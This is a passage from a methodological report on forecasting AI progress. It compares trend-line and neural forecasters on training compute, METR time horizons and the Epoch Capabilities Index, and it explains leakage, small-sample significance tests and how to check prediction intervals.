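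The difference matters most just after a jump. In quarter 6, the random walk starts from the record of 1.3, adds the average past step of 0.26 twice and forecasts 1.82 for quarter 8. The actual record is 1.4, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 2.6. A regression line through the first six records forecasts 1.53, which is too high by a factor of only 1.3. This example favors regression because each shock affects a single model and the shocks do not accumulate.

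A neural forecaster that starts from the latest level has the same problem as the random walk. It could also forecast no further growth after a flat stretch. Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that Chronos-2 handled artificial staircases well, but real records are much less regular.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence from real data, using the best score each AI research agent had reached so far in its run. Given the first 5–20% of a run, no forecaster did better than repeating the last value. Compared with that baseline, errors were 11% higher for the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, 5% higher for the language model Claude Opus 5 and 8% higher for LC-PFN, although the uncertainty ranges all included no difference. During flat stretches, the language models forecast gains that never came. Repeating the last value would still be a poor forecast of the AI frontier several years ahead, because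 the frontier has kept moving for years, whereas an agent can stop improving for the rest of its run.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by using more than the single best system. Epoch AI's dashboard fits its compute trend to the top five models, so the series depends less on one very large run. METR's original frontier trend was more selective. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* counts 15 models that METR had labeled state of the art.

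The number of releases also affects a record. If models are normally distributed around an average, the best of two is expected to be about 0.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of ten about 1.5. Going from two releases per quarter to ten would therefore raise the expected record even if the average model did not improve. This affects both trend lines and neural models, because the record is their only input.

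Estimates of how fast training compute grows can depend heavily on which systems are counted. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* cites an estimate by Amodei and Hernandez that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018 (about 11.5-fold growth per year). Sarma and colleagues cite growth of four to six times per year for frontier models since 2010. The periods differ, but they overlap enough that part of the gap probably comes from which systems each study counted.

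Irregular release dates are mainly a problem for neural models. A regression uses each AI model's release date, and a random walk can adjust its steps for the time between releases. With growth of 0.70 powers of ten per year, the expected step over nine months is 0.53, with three times the variance of a three-month step. Many networks need equally spaced data, and converting the releases to quarters adds more flat stretches. Delays in METR's measurements make the end of the series look flat, which can hurt both kinds of method.

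### Missing compute estimates

Forecasters could try to improve a capability forecast by adding training compute as an input. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined whether the public data are good enough for this. Costa assembled records for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026, 27 closed and 35 with open weights. These systems are a selected sample, so percentages calculated from them may not hold for all AI models.

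All 35 open systems had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed system from 2026. METR time horizons were available for 26 systems, all closed. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

Forecasting capability from release dates doesn't require compute estimates. But seven points are too few to estimate reliably how compute affects the time horizon, whether with a line or a neural network. The estimates are also not missing at random, since they depend on what companies disclose. If the largest recent systems lack estimates, the compute record will be too low near its end, and any method fitted to it will probably forecast too little growth.

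Even complete data might not help a pretrained forecaster much. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a second series that contained the future values of the first, and on random walks its error hardly changed. In another test, they supplied future Nvidia stock prices as an advance indicator. The error of DLinear, a small linear model, fell by 62%, while Chronos-2's fell by only 6%. Compute is a much weaker predictor of future capability than a series that already contains the values being forecast.

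### When the test changes

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* explains that version 1.1 added longer tasks to the set behind METR's time horizon and removed flawed ones. If a forecaster appends the new results to the old ones without adjusting for this change, some of its effect will look like AI progress.

Costa compared the two versions using seven systems that METR had measured on both. He fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the new time horizon to the logarithm of the old one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which would shift the trend up or down without changing its growth rate. The estimated slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, when the horizon doubles on the old version, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 (2^1.206) on the new one.

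This link becomes more uncertain the further a forecast extends. The central estimate is that tenfold growth on the old version corresponds to about 16-fold growth on the new one, with an interval of 10.5-fold to 24.5-fold. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, which can make the slope too low. Costa estimates that detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 shared systems, assuming the same noise and spread.

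METR's long-run doubling time fell from about seven months in its original trend to 196 days in the revised one, a smaller change than the slope of 1.206 would suggest. The two fits included different models, and a relationship estimated from seven systems may not hold over the whole range. Still, a trend line fitted across the two versions would have the wrong slope, and a network could fit the revision as an acceleration.

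The choice of scale can cause a similar problem. Costa compared scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with scores on the harder MMLU-Pro. Across six models, the slope was 0.98 with logits but 1.31 with raw percentages. Switching to MMLU-Pro therefore appears to change the rate of progress in raw percentages but hardly at all in logits.

### Equal steps that differ in difficulty

A time horizon can also grow unevenly while ability improves steadily. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between task difficulty and the logarithm of human completion time with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems. With this curve, they found that difficulty barely rises as completion time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Their models also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method.

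Suppose each doubling of the time a task takes humans usually adds one unit of difficulty, but only a quarter of a unit between 2 and 30 minutes. If AI ability improves by one unit every six months, the time horizon normally doubles every six months, but between 2 and 30 minutes it doubles every six weeks. A log-linear trend would show this as faster progress, and a network might learn a pattern of acceleration followed by slowing.

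The real frontier crossed most of this range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. METR's fit beginning in 2023 therefore includes a period when a given improvement in ability raised the horizon unusually far, which may have made the estimated growth rate too high for longer tasks. But the horizon kept growing at a similar pace after it passed 30 minutes, so the flat range can't explain all of the recent growth.

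The human times are uncertain. METR typically had about four people attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

Ho and colleagues developed the method that the ECI uses to combine benchmarks. Each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score is

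score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2 and their difficulties are 1 and 3. A model that scores 88% on the easier benchmark has a capability of about 2, so it should score about 12% on the harder one. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks show how much the two difficulties differ. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

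Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, but the comparison depends on the rest of the data. Adding a benchmark can change the estimated capability of a model released years earlier. The results also depend on how many similar benchmarks the collection contains. Splitting one benchmark into two would make it count about twice as much.

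A single capability number leaves out differences between skills. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. If developers focused more on coding, the measured growth rate would depend partly on how many coding benchmarks the index included.

The newest and hardest benchmarks add another source of error. Few models score well on them, so there is little information about their difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate it. These benchmarks also best distinguish the newest models. The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units per year, so small estimation errors can decide which model sets the record.

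These errors hurt a random walk, or a network that relies heavily on recent values, more than a regression line. No method can correct an error that all the models share, such as a poor selection of benchmarks.

### Algorithmic efficiency as a model output

Ho and colleagues estimate algorithmic efficiency by separating improvements in capability into a part that comes from more compute and a part that comes from better algorithms:

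*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *F* is training compute, *k* is the capability gained per unit increase in ln *F*, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three LLaMA families from Meta. Models in a family use the same training methods, so differences in capability should come mostly from compute. If *b* rises by Δ*b* per year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*) per year.

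A rough calculation shows why *k* matters so much. The frontier improved by 0.55 capability units per year, and training compute grew about fivefold. In the formula, the gain from algorithms is what remains after subtracting the gain from compute.

| Value of *k* | Gain from fivefold compute | Remaining gain | Implied growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3 times |
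| 0.168 (average) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5 times |
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20 times |

Ho and colleagues' own estimates, which use the compute of individual models, are 4, 6 and 20 times per year. A smaller *k* raises the result both by leaving more progress to attribute to algorithms and by making each unit of that progress equivalent to more compute.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6 was a revision of the 2.8 in Epoch AI's original study, and other estimates range from Tadepalli's 2.5 to MIRI's 60. The central estimate also depends on the choice of models. It rose from 6 to 9 when Ho and colleagues selected the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable ones.

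This uncertainty affects log-linear trends and neural networks equally. Changing *k* changes the whole history of the efficiency series, so a method can forecast that series accurately and still be wrong about real efficiency. Data on more models would not fix this if *k* stayed wrong. Ho and colleagues also assume that *k* is constant, although new algorithms might help more at large scales than at small ones.

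### What a network could learn from related series

A network can make up for a short series by learning from related ones, as the best M4 entries did. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea by adding the complete curves of three similar past runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's input. The model's error on loss curves fell by 39%. Adding three random runs instead reduced it by only 3%, which could easily be chance.

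The benefit depends on having data from closely related runs. One of the study's simplest methods finds the five past runs with the most similar early curves and averages how they continued. When the database included runs from the same experiment that differed only in settings such as the learning rate, the method's error was 15% of the error from repeating the last value. Without those runs, the figure was 43%, slightly worse than LC-PFN's 38%.

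No other data series resembles the AI frontier as closely as training runs from the same experiment resemble each other. A network could learn from older technologies, or from the many benchmarks whose scores have already risen from near zero to near the maximum. Learning from those benchmarks is promising for benchmark forecasts, because LC-PFN's results show that a network can learn how curves typically slow down and then outperform a simple formula. An S-shaped curve already includes a slowdown near the ceiling, but a network might estimate more accurately when the slowdown will begin.

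The same training could make forecasts of compute or the ECI too low, because neither has a ceiling like the 100% limit on benchmark scores.

A pool of AI series also contains fewer independent examples than series. In Costa's sample, 52 of the 71 benchmark results and other quantitative findings (73%) came from METR's time-horizon program. By his measure of concentration, the evidence was equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. If a network were trained on 38 benchmarks, the arrival of reasoning models could appear in dozens of the training series, although it happened only once.

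## How should a fair head-to-head test be run?

A fair comparison of trend lines and neural forecasters can use existing public data on training compute, the ECI and METR's time horizon. It is hard to keep later information out of forecasts dated to the past, and to draw the right conclusion from very few outcomes.

### What to fix in advance

Anyone who tests methods on past data already knows roughly how the series turned out. Fixing the design before making any forecasts limits how much that knowledge can influence the result. Ebrahim and colleagues did this for their simulations and also wrote down five predictions, none of which fully held. But they had not specified what would count as success, so they had to judge each prediction by the overall pattern of results. A test on AI data should therefore also fix the rule for declaring a winner in advance.

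The target needs an exact definition. For compute, it could be the base-10 logarithm of the training compute of the largest AI model released by the end of each quarter. For METR's results, it could be the base-2 logarithm of the longest time horizon. For the ECI, it could be the highest score so far.

The tester should state the rule for which models count as frontier instead of relying on a database's label. In early 2025, Epoch AI labeled a model as frontier if it was in the top five by training compute at its release, but its current documentation uses the top ten. An average over frontier models would fall when the rule changed, even if the models stayed the same. Pimpale and colleagues counted a model as frontier if no earlier model had a higher score, which requires no such cutoff.

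The simplest error measure is the absolute error on the chosen scale. For compute on a log10 scale, an error of 0.30 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of two. MASE works less well on short histories because its denominator is also an estimate. Ebrahim and colleagues found that, for one kind of simulated seasonal series with 24 points, the denominator typically varied by about a third from one series to the next.

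Finally, the tester fixes the forecast dates and horizons. For example, the models could make forecasts at the end of every quarter from December 2020, with the last outcome being for September 2026.

| Forecast horizon | Quarterly forecasts | Non-overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 | 11 |
| 12 months | 20 | 5 |
| 24 months | 16 | 2 |
| 36 months | 12 | 1 |

The compute target covers all AI models because a series limited to language models would have almost no data from before the 2020 forecasts. METR's time-horizon data begin with models from 2019, so forecasts of the time horizon have to start later and will be fewer.

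### Rebuilding what forecasters knew

A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. A forecast dated June 2023 should use the June 2023 vintage, which can differ a good deal from today's data for the same period. This is because Epoch AI adds older models to its database when it identifies them as notable, and sometimes enters a compute estimate long after adding the model.

Suppose a developer releases a record-size model in March 2023, and Epoch AI first estimates its compute in September and revises the estimate in 2025. The June 2023 forecast can't use the model's compute. The December 2023 forecast uses the first estimate, and only forecasts made after the revision use the new one. If the tester filtered today's database by release date, the June forecast would use an estimate that didn't exist yet.

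Each measurement needs a publication date as well as the model's release date. Costa's audit of AI data lists releases, results, revisions and corrections as separately dated events, so a tester can filter out anything published after the forecast date. Epoch AI updates its downloadable file daily, so a tester can save a copy on each future forecast date. For past dates, the tester has to find archived copies or reconstruct them from publication dates.

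METR first published time horizons in March 2025, so no real vintages of the data exist before then. A forecast dated 2023 can still use later measurements of the models released by that date, but the tester should report such forecasts separately because later measurements can differ from the first ones, as they did in METR's January 2026 revision. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing a modelling mistake then lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. METR provides its raw data and analysis code, so a tester can refit the horizons using only the models and methods available on a given date.

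The ECI is harder to reconstruct because Epoch AI periodically re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive. On November 4, 2026, it also announced a switch to a Bayesian model. The two models that set the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, did not exist in 2023. A tester could fix the scale with two models old enough to appear in every vintage, so that forecasts and outcomes have the same units.

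Outcome data also get revised, so the tester has to choose which version to use for scoring. One reasonable rule is to use the data available three months after the target date, and to drop an outcome for every entrant if it is still missing then. Missing compute estimates for recent closed models could remove several outcomes. Scoring everything again on the newest data would show whether revisions change the ranking. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with an older economic model called the Phillips curve, includes a similar check, testing each method's errors on the data available at the time against its errors on revised data.

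The final outcomes also contain measurement error. Epoch AI gives the reasoning model o1-mini an ECI score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That interval is 5 points wide, and the frontier gains only about 7 points in six months, so measurement error could determine which forecaster scores better in a close test at the shortest horizon.

### The entrants

Each method makes new forecasts at every date from the same vintage.

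| Entrant | How to produce its forecast |
|---|---|
| Last value | Repeat the current record |
| Regression on time | Fit a straight line to the whole history by least squares |
| Random walk with drift | Add the average past step to the current record for each step ahead |
| Damped trend | Estimate the level, trend and damping factor from the series |
| Theta | Use the standard version with equal weights |
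| Simple combination | Average the random walk with drift, damped trend and Theta |
| ES-RNN or N-BEATS | Train on M4's yearly series and past technology costs, then freeze the shared weights |
| Pretrained forecaster | Supply the history, with no refitting |

The combined forecast is a strong competitor and takes little effort to compute. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that the absolute error of the mean of several forecasts is never larger than the average of their individual absolute errors. The mean can still do worse than the best forecast, but the tester doesn't have to know in advance which forecast will be best.

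M4's yearly data and Farmer and Lafond's technology costs both end before December 2020, so a network can be trained on them without using data from the test period. ES-RNN and N-BEATS were also available by then, so a forecaster could have used them. The training series have one value per year and the test series have four, so the tester can give the network every fourth value, counting back from the forecast date, and use it to forecast one, two and three years ahead. The six-month forecast is then halfway between the current record and the one-year forecast. Running the simple methods on the same yearly values would show whether the spacing affects the comparison.

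All the methods should work on the same scale except ES-RNN, which takes logarithms itself and so needs raw compute and raw time horizons. The tester then takes the logarithm of ES-RNN's forecasts before scoring them.

The simple methods need as much care as the networks, since weak baselines are Hyndman's main criticism of research on pretrained forecasters. Even the choice of software can weaken a baseline. On one set of simulated series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 2.41 in one package and 1.04 in another, because the first package's optimizer had settled on a poor parameter value. A tester who used only the first package would have credited a rival method with a large advantage that came from a software problem.

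### Leakage

Most of these dates don't allow a clean test of pretrained forecasters. According to Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3's documented training data include Google searches up to the end of 2022 and Wikipedia page views up to November 2023. Those data could include the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release, which a forecaster in 2021 couldn't have known about.

Starting the pretrained model's forecasts in December 2023 avoids the documented overlap but leaves only eight one-year forecasts, with two non-overlapping windows. But TimesFM-3's developers could have chosen between versions using any data available before its release on August 31, 2026. A test that avoids both problems has to use outcomes from after the release, and the first one-year forecasts that meet this condition will resolve in autumn 2027. Forecasts from earlier dates can still provide supporting evidence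 if the tester labels them clearly.

Tuning a forecaster after seeing the outcomes is a less obvious kind of leakage. METR's fits to data starting in 2019 and 2024 gave two-year forecasts that differed by a factor of more than 20, so a tester who picks the fitting window after seeing the outcomes can make the trend line look good or bad. The window should follow the same rule at every forecast date, such as "all available data" or "the latest three years". If both rules seem reasonable, the test can include both versions.

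The tester can also choose a network's size, learning rate and number of training steps on held-out technology series, but not on the AI series. Intermediate measures need the same care. When Pimpale and colleagues tested their general measure of ability, they calculated it only from data available at each point and left out the benchmark they were predicting. Their other measure, Elo, is harder to date correctly because an older model's rating taken today can reflect comparisons with models released later.

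### Paired differences and overlapping windows

Some periods are hard for every method. A comparison should therefore use the difference between two methods' losses on the same outcome:

*d*(*t*) = loss of method A − loss of method B

If *d* is negative on average, method A did better. Taking the difference removes much of the effect of surprises that hurt both methods.

The differences are still not independent. One-year forecasts made in March and June share nine months, so one unexpected model release can affect both. Twenty quarterly forecasts contain only about five non-overlapping windows. The extra forecasts help check whether the result depends on the starting month, but each adds much less information than an independent forecast would.

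Testing more AI series also helps less than it seems to, because the same releases drive most of them. If *k* series have loss differences with a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent series. With an illustrative correlation of 0.6, three series are worth 1.4 and ten are worth 1.6. Five windows on three such series would then provide about seven independent comparisons instead of 15.

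### The Diebold-Mariano test

Economists usually test paired differences with a method from Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. For *N* forecasts, the statistic is

DM = √*N* × (average of *d*) / *s*

where *s*² estimates the long-run variance of the differences, which allows for the dependence between neighboring forecasts. For a horizon of *h* quarters, the usual estimate is

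*s*² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ*ₕ*₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences *j* quarters apart. In large samples, a DM value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The test is popular because it works with almost any error measure and doesn't require normally distributed errors. But its variance estimate is unreliable in small samples and can even be negative, in which case the test statistic can't be calculated. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports simulations of forecasts six steps ahead in which the estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. The 24-month AI test has 16 forecasts and a horizon of eight steps, so its estimate would probably be negative more often than in the paper's 16-forecast case.

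The 36-month test can't be computed. It has 12 forecasts and a horizon of 12 quarters, so the formula adds up every covariance in the sample. These sum to zero whatever the data, so the statistic would require dividing by zero.

Harvey and colleagues describe a standard small-sample correction that shrinks the statistic and compares it with a Student *t* distribution. With 20 forecasts made four quarters ahead, the original statistic would have to exceed about 2.54 instead of 1.96. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, combine a variance estimate that cannot be negative with larger critical values. For 20 forecasts and an estimate that spans four quarters, their formula gives a critical value of 2.57.

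Coroneo and Iacone re-examined surveys of professional economic forecasters with these corrections and found that part of the forecasters' apparent advantage over a random walk was spurious. One of the surveys covered about 11 years of quarterly data, roughly twice as long as the AI test.

Better critical values reduce false positives, but they don't make up for too little information. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the Diebold-Mariano test becomes less able to detect a real difference as the loss differences become more strongly correlated over time. Ebrahim and colleagues planned to use the test on real data but dropped it because three forecast dates per series gave it no power. They instead averaged each series' errors over its dates and compared methods across 1,000 series, which isn't possible with three AI series.

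A simulation can replace the standard critical values, as when Farmer and Lafond used simulated data to judge their overlapping forecasts. The tester generates thousands of artificial datasets with known growth and realistic shocks, then runs the whole test on each one. The share of datasets in which a network beats the trend by at least the observed margin estimates how likely a result that large is by chance. This estimate depends on the assumed process, so the tester should try both shocks that accumulate and shocks that vanish.

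The Diebold-Mariano test can also mislead when outcomes rarely fall outside the prediction intervals being compared. The narrower interval then tends to look better because it gets a better score for width in nearly every period. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) reports that in one simulation with 250 forecasts, the test favored the narrower interval in 12% of samples. When very few misses are expected, no valid test has much power, and a significant Diebold-Mariano result is usually an error.

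Diebold stresses in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the test was meant to compare forecasts, not models. If a particular N-BEATS network significantly beat the trend line between 2020 and 2026, the result would support a claim about those forecasts, but it would not show that neural networks are generally better models of AI progress.

### How many comparisons a 10% gain needs

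The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For independent paired comparisons, the required number is approximately

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *g*)²

where *g* is the gain in accuracy and *s* is now the standard deviation of the paired differences, both as shares of the baseline's average loss. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power.

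Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the network's true average loss is 10% lower than the trend line's. Then *n* is (2.8 × 0.5/0.1)² = 196 independent comparisons. A single series provides only one independent one-year comparison per year, so collecting that many would take 196 years.

The result depends strongly on *s*, which is smaller when two methods make similar forecasts. Ebrahim and colleagues report errors for TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA that imply a typical *s* of about 0.3, but they averaged each loss over 12 steps, which reduces the noise.

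| True gain in accuracy | Comparisons needed if *s* = 0.5 | Comparisons needed if *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,178 | 784 |
| 10% | 196 | 71 |
| 20% | 49 | 18 |
| 50% | 8 | 3 |

The formula ignores the uncertainty in *s*, so it underestimates the smallest gain the test could reliably detect when there are very few comparisons. With five comparisons and *s* at 0.5, including this uncertainty raises that gain to about 84%.

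ES-RNN beat the random walk with drift by about 3% on M4's yearly data. A test on AI series could not detect an advantage of that size within any useful period, so a finding of no significant difference would not be evidence that the methods are equally accurate.

### What a small test can still show

A few test windows are enough to reveal a large failure. If compute keeps growing fivefold per year, a network that forecasts each yearly rise in log compute to be half the previous one will be too low by a factor of about 30 after three years. Some failures, such as a forecast that a record high will decrease, are visible before any outcome arrives, and the tester can count them.

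Long horizons have few test windows, but they separate growth from no growth more clearly. The earlier worked example used illustrative yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.35. Over six months, growth raises the logarithm of compute by 0.35, while the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of 0.25. Over three years, growth raises it by 2.1, while the standard deviation is 0.61. Repeating the last value may therefore compete reasonably well at six months but do very poorly at 36. The tester should report each horizon separately, since an average would depend mostly on the longest one.

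The test can also show whether a method's errors tend to go in one direction. If a method is equally likely to be too high or too low, five independent errors will all have the same sign one time in 16, so that result is only moderate evidence of bias. A general acceleration in AI progress would also make most methods too low. Comparing the methods' average signed errors is more informative. If the random walk is too low by 0.1 on average and the network by 0.6, the network has probably carried over slower growth from its training data.

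The ranking should also hold when any one year or any one record-setting model is left out. In the test by Ebrahim and colleagues on recent economic data, TimesFM-3 was statistically level with the main statistical methods over 18 months. Over the last eight months alone, its average error was higher than that of every method except the naive benchmarks. A change like this shows that the ranking is unstable, but not which period is more representative.

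A decision rule could combine these checks. For example, a forecaster might switch to a network only if its average loss is at least 20% lower than the random walk's at both 12 and 24 months, it makes no impossible forecasts, and it keeps its lead when any single year is left out. This rule prevents the tester from choosing the most flattering measure afterward, though it cannot guarantee that the network is better.

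The cleanest test uses forecasts made before the outcomes are known. If the tester publishes every entrant's forecasts and saves the data and software in December 2026, no later information can leak into the forecasts. The six-month forecasts would resolve in June 2027 and the 36-month forecasts in December 2029.

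## How should prediction intervals be checked?

A method can beat another on point forecasts and still have prediction intervals that are much too narrow. To check the intervals, the tester needs a list of every forecast with its date, horizon, interval and outcome. Intervals can be wrong in several ways, so the tester runs several checks on this list.

### Counting misses at each horizon

The basic check is to measure coverage separately at each horizon, because intervals that are too wide at six months and too narrow at three years can look correct on average.

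Evaluators should also count outcomes above and below the interval separately. A 90% interval usually runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about 5% of outcomes should fall above it and about 5% below. If ten of 100 outcomes fall outside the interval and all ten are above it, the coverage is right but the forecasts are too low.

Common summary measures don't show whether coverage was above or below the target. In M4, the M Open Forecasting Center's measure gave 90% and 100% coverage the same score because both are five percentage points from the 95% target. Michael and colleagues used a similar measure for 80% intervals. They also measured how far outcomes fell outside the intervals on average, since a method that rarely misses can still miss by a lot. On the Polish electricity data, this distance more than quadrupled for the pretrained model Moirai-2.0 as the forecast horizon grew.

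With few forecasts, the count says little about the true coverage. If *n* forecasts are independent and each has a probability *p* of missing, the chance of exactly *k* misses is

[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Ten 90% intervals will produce three or more misses 7% of the time if their true coverage is 90%, and 62% of the time if it is 70%. A tester who rejects intervals after three misses would therefore accept 38% of forecasters whose intervals miss three times as often as they should.

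| Independent 90% intervals | Misses needed to reject | Chance of rejection if true coverage is 90% | If it is 80% | If it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 32% | 62% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 9 | 6% | 69% | 98% |
| 100 | 16 | 4% | 87% | over 99% |

AI series provide even fewer forecasts, with only five non-overlapping one-year windows since 2020. Rejecting after two misses would catch intervals with a true coverage of 70% only 47% of the time, and would wrongly reject correct intervals 8% of the time.

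Intervals that are too wide are harder to detect than intervals that are too narrow. Ten well-calibrated 90% intervals have a 35% chance of all containing their outcomes, so a perfect record over ten forecasts does not show that the intervals are too wide. The chance of a perfect record falls below 5% only at 29 forecasts.

Counting misses above and below the intervals separately makes a small sample more informative about bias. With ten correct 90% intervals, three or more outcomes will fall above their intervals about 1% of the time. If the forecasts are normal with the right spread but are centered one standard deviation too low, this happens about half the time. Checking for three or more misses in either direction combined would detect that bias about as often, but would give a false alarm 7% of the time when the intervals are correct.

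### The probability integral transform

Coverage only records whether an outcome was inside the interval. The probability integral transform (PIT) records where it fell in the whole forecast distribution:

PIT = *F*(*y*)

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome *y* is *F*(*y*), the forecast probability of a value at or below *y*. Suppose the forecast for next year's growth in log compute is normal, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.35. An outcome of 0.70 has a PIT of 0.50, and an outcome of 1.05 has a PIT of 0.84. A central 90% interval contains the outcome when the PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95.

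If the forecast distributions are right, PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. According to Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, a U-shaped histogram of PITs often means the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a triangle means they are biased. The table gives examples for normal distributions.

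| Forecast distribution | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Standard deviation half the correct size | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| Standard deviation twice the correct size | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Center one standard deviation too low | 1% | 12% | 39% |

A histogram with 10 or 20 bars needs a large sample. For small samples, Gneiting and colleagues consider it enough to plot the share of PITs at or below each value and compare the plot with a diagonal line. With five or ten outcomes, the tester can list the PITs instead of plotting them.

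Two kinds of AI forecast need an adjustment. The first is a forecast from TimesFM-3, whose nine quantiles show only which tenth of the distribution contains the outcome, not its exact PIT. The second is a forecast of a frontier series, which may not change for a whole quarter. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of no new record, and none occurs. Assigning a PIT of 0.30 every time this happens would create an artificial peak there. The usual solution is to draw a random value from the range that the outcome covers, in this case 0 to 0.30. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives the formula.

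Evenly spread PITs do not prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who randomly picks one of three faulty methods for each forecast. One method is too high by half a standard deviation, another is too low by the same amount, and the third has a standard deviation 30% too large. Too many outcomes fall near the ends of the forecast distribution under the two biased methods, and too many fall near the middle under the wide one. These errors nearly cancel, so the combined PIT histogram is almost flat. In a simulation, the forecaster's 90% intervals contained 89.5% of outcomes.

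The same cancellation can occur between pooled AI series, so the tester should also examine each series separately.

The strictest standard is auto-calibration, which requires that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Resin and colleagues explain that this is hard to check in practice except for yes-or-no outcomes. A forecaster rarely issues exactly the same distribution twice, so each has too few outcomes to compare it with. They recommend combining several weaker checks, since each can miss errors that another would find.

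### The interval score

Neither coverage nor the PIT measures how precise a forecast is. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, one forecaster always issued the same distribution, based on the long-run frequency of outcomes. Its 90% intervals contained 90.7% of outcomes but were 41% wider than those of an ideal forecaster who used all the available information.

The interval score combines width and misses in a single penalty. For an interval from *L* to *U* with a stated coverage of 1 − α, the score for an outcome *y* is

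(*U* − *L*) + (2/α) × (distance by which *y* falls outside)

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the interval adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better.

| Interval | Score if the outcome is 3.0 | Score if the outcome is 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 6 |
| 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 |

The factor 2/α plays the same role as the weights in the pinball loss. It makes the expected score of a 90% interval lowest when its ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles. A forecaster therefore cannot expect to improve the score by stating an interval narrower or wider than the one they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

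The interval score can also show that the narrowest interval with correct coverage is not the best one. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts of a series whose volatility kept changing, three kinds of 95% interval all contained about 95% of outcomes. The narrowest kind had an average width of 3.79 and a score of 10.64, while another had an average width of 4.00 and a better score of 9.55. The narrowest kind scored worse because its intervals shrank when the next value was most uncertain, so its misses received larger penalties.

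In a small sample, a single miss can decide which method has the better score. In the earlier compute example, the five-year 90% interval was 1.84 powers of ten wide with regression and 4.28 with the random walk. If both intervals contain the outcome, regression's score is better by 2.44. If only the random walk's interval contains it, regression's score is worse when the outcome is more than 0.122 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.3, outside the regression interval. The tester should therefore report the average width and the average penalty for misses separately, as well as their sum.

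M4's organizers used the mean scaled interval score (MSIS) to combine results from series measured in different units. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula, which divides the average interval score over the forecast period by the same average past change that MASE uses. With M4's 95% intervals, each unit by which an observation fell outside its interval added 40 to that observation's interval score before scaling.

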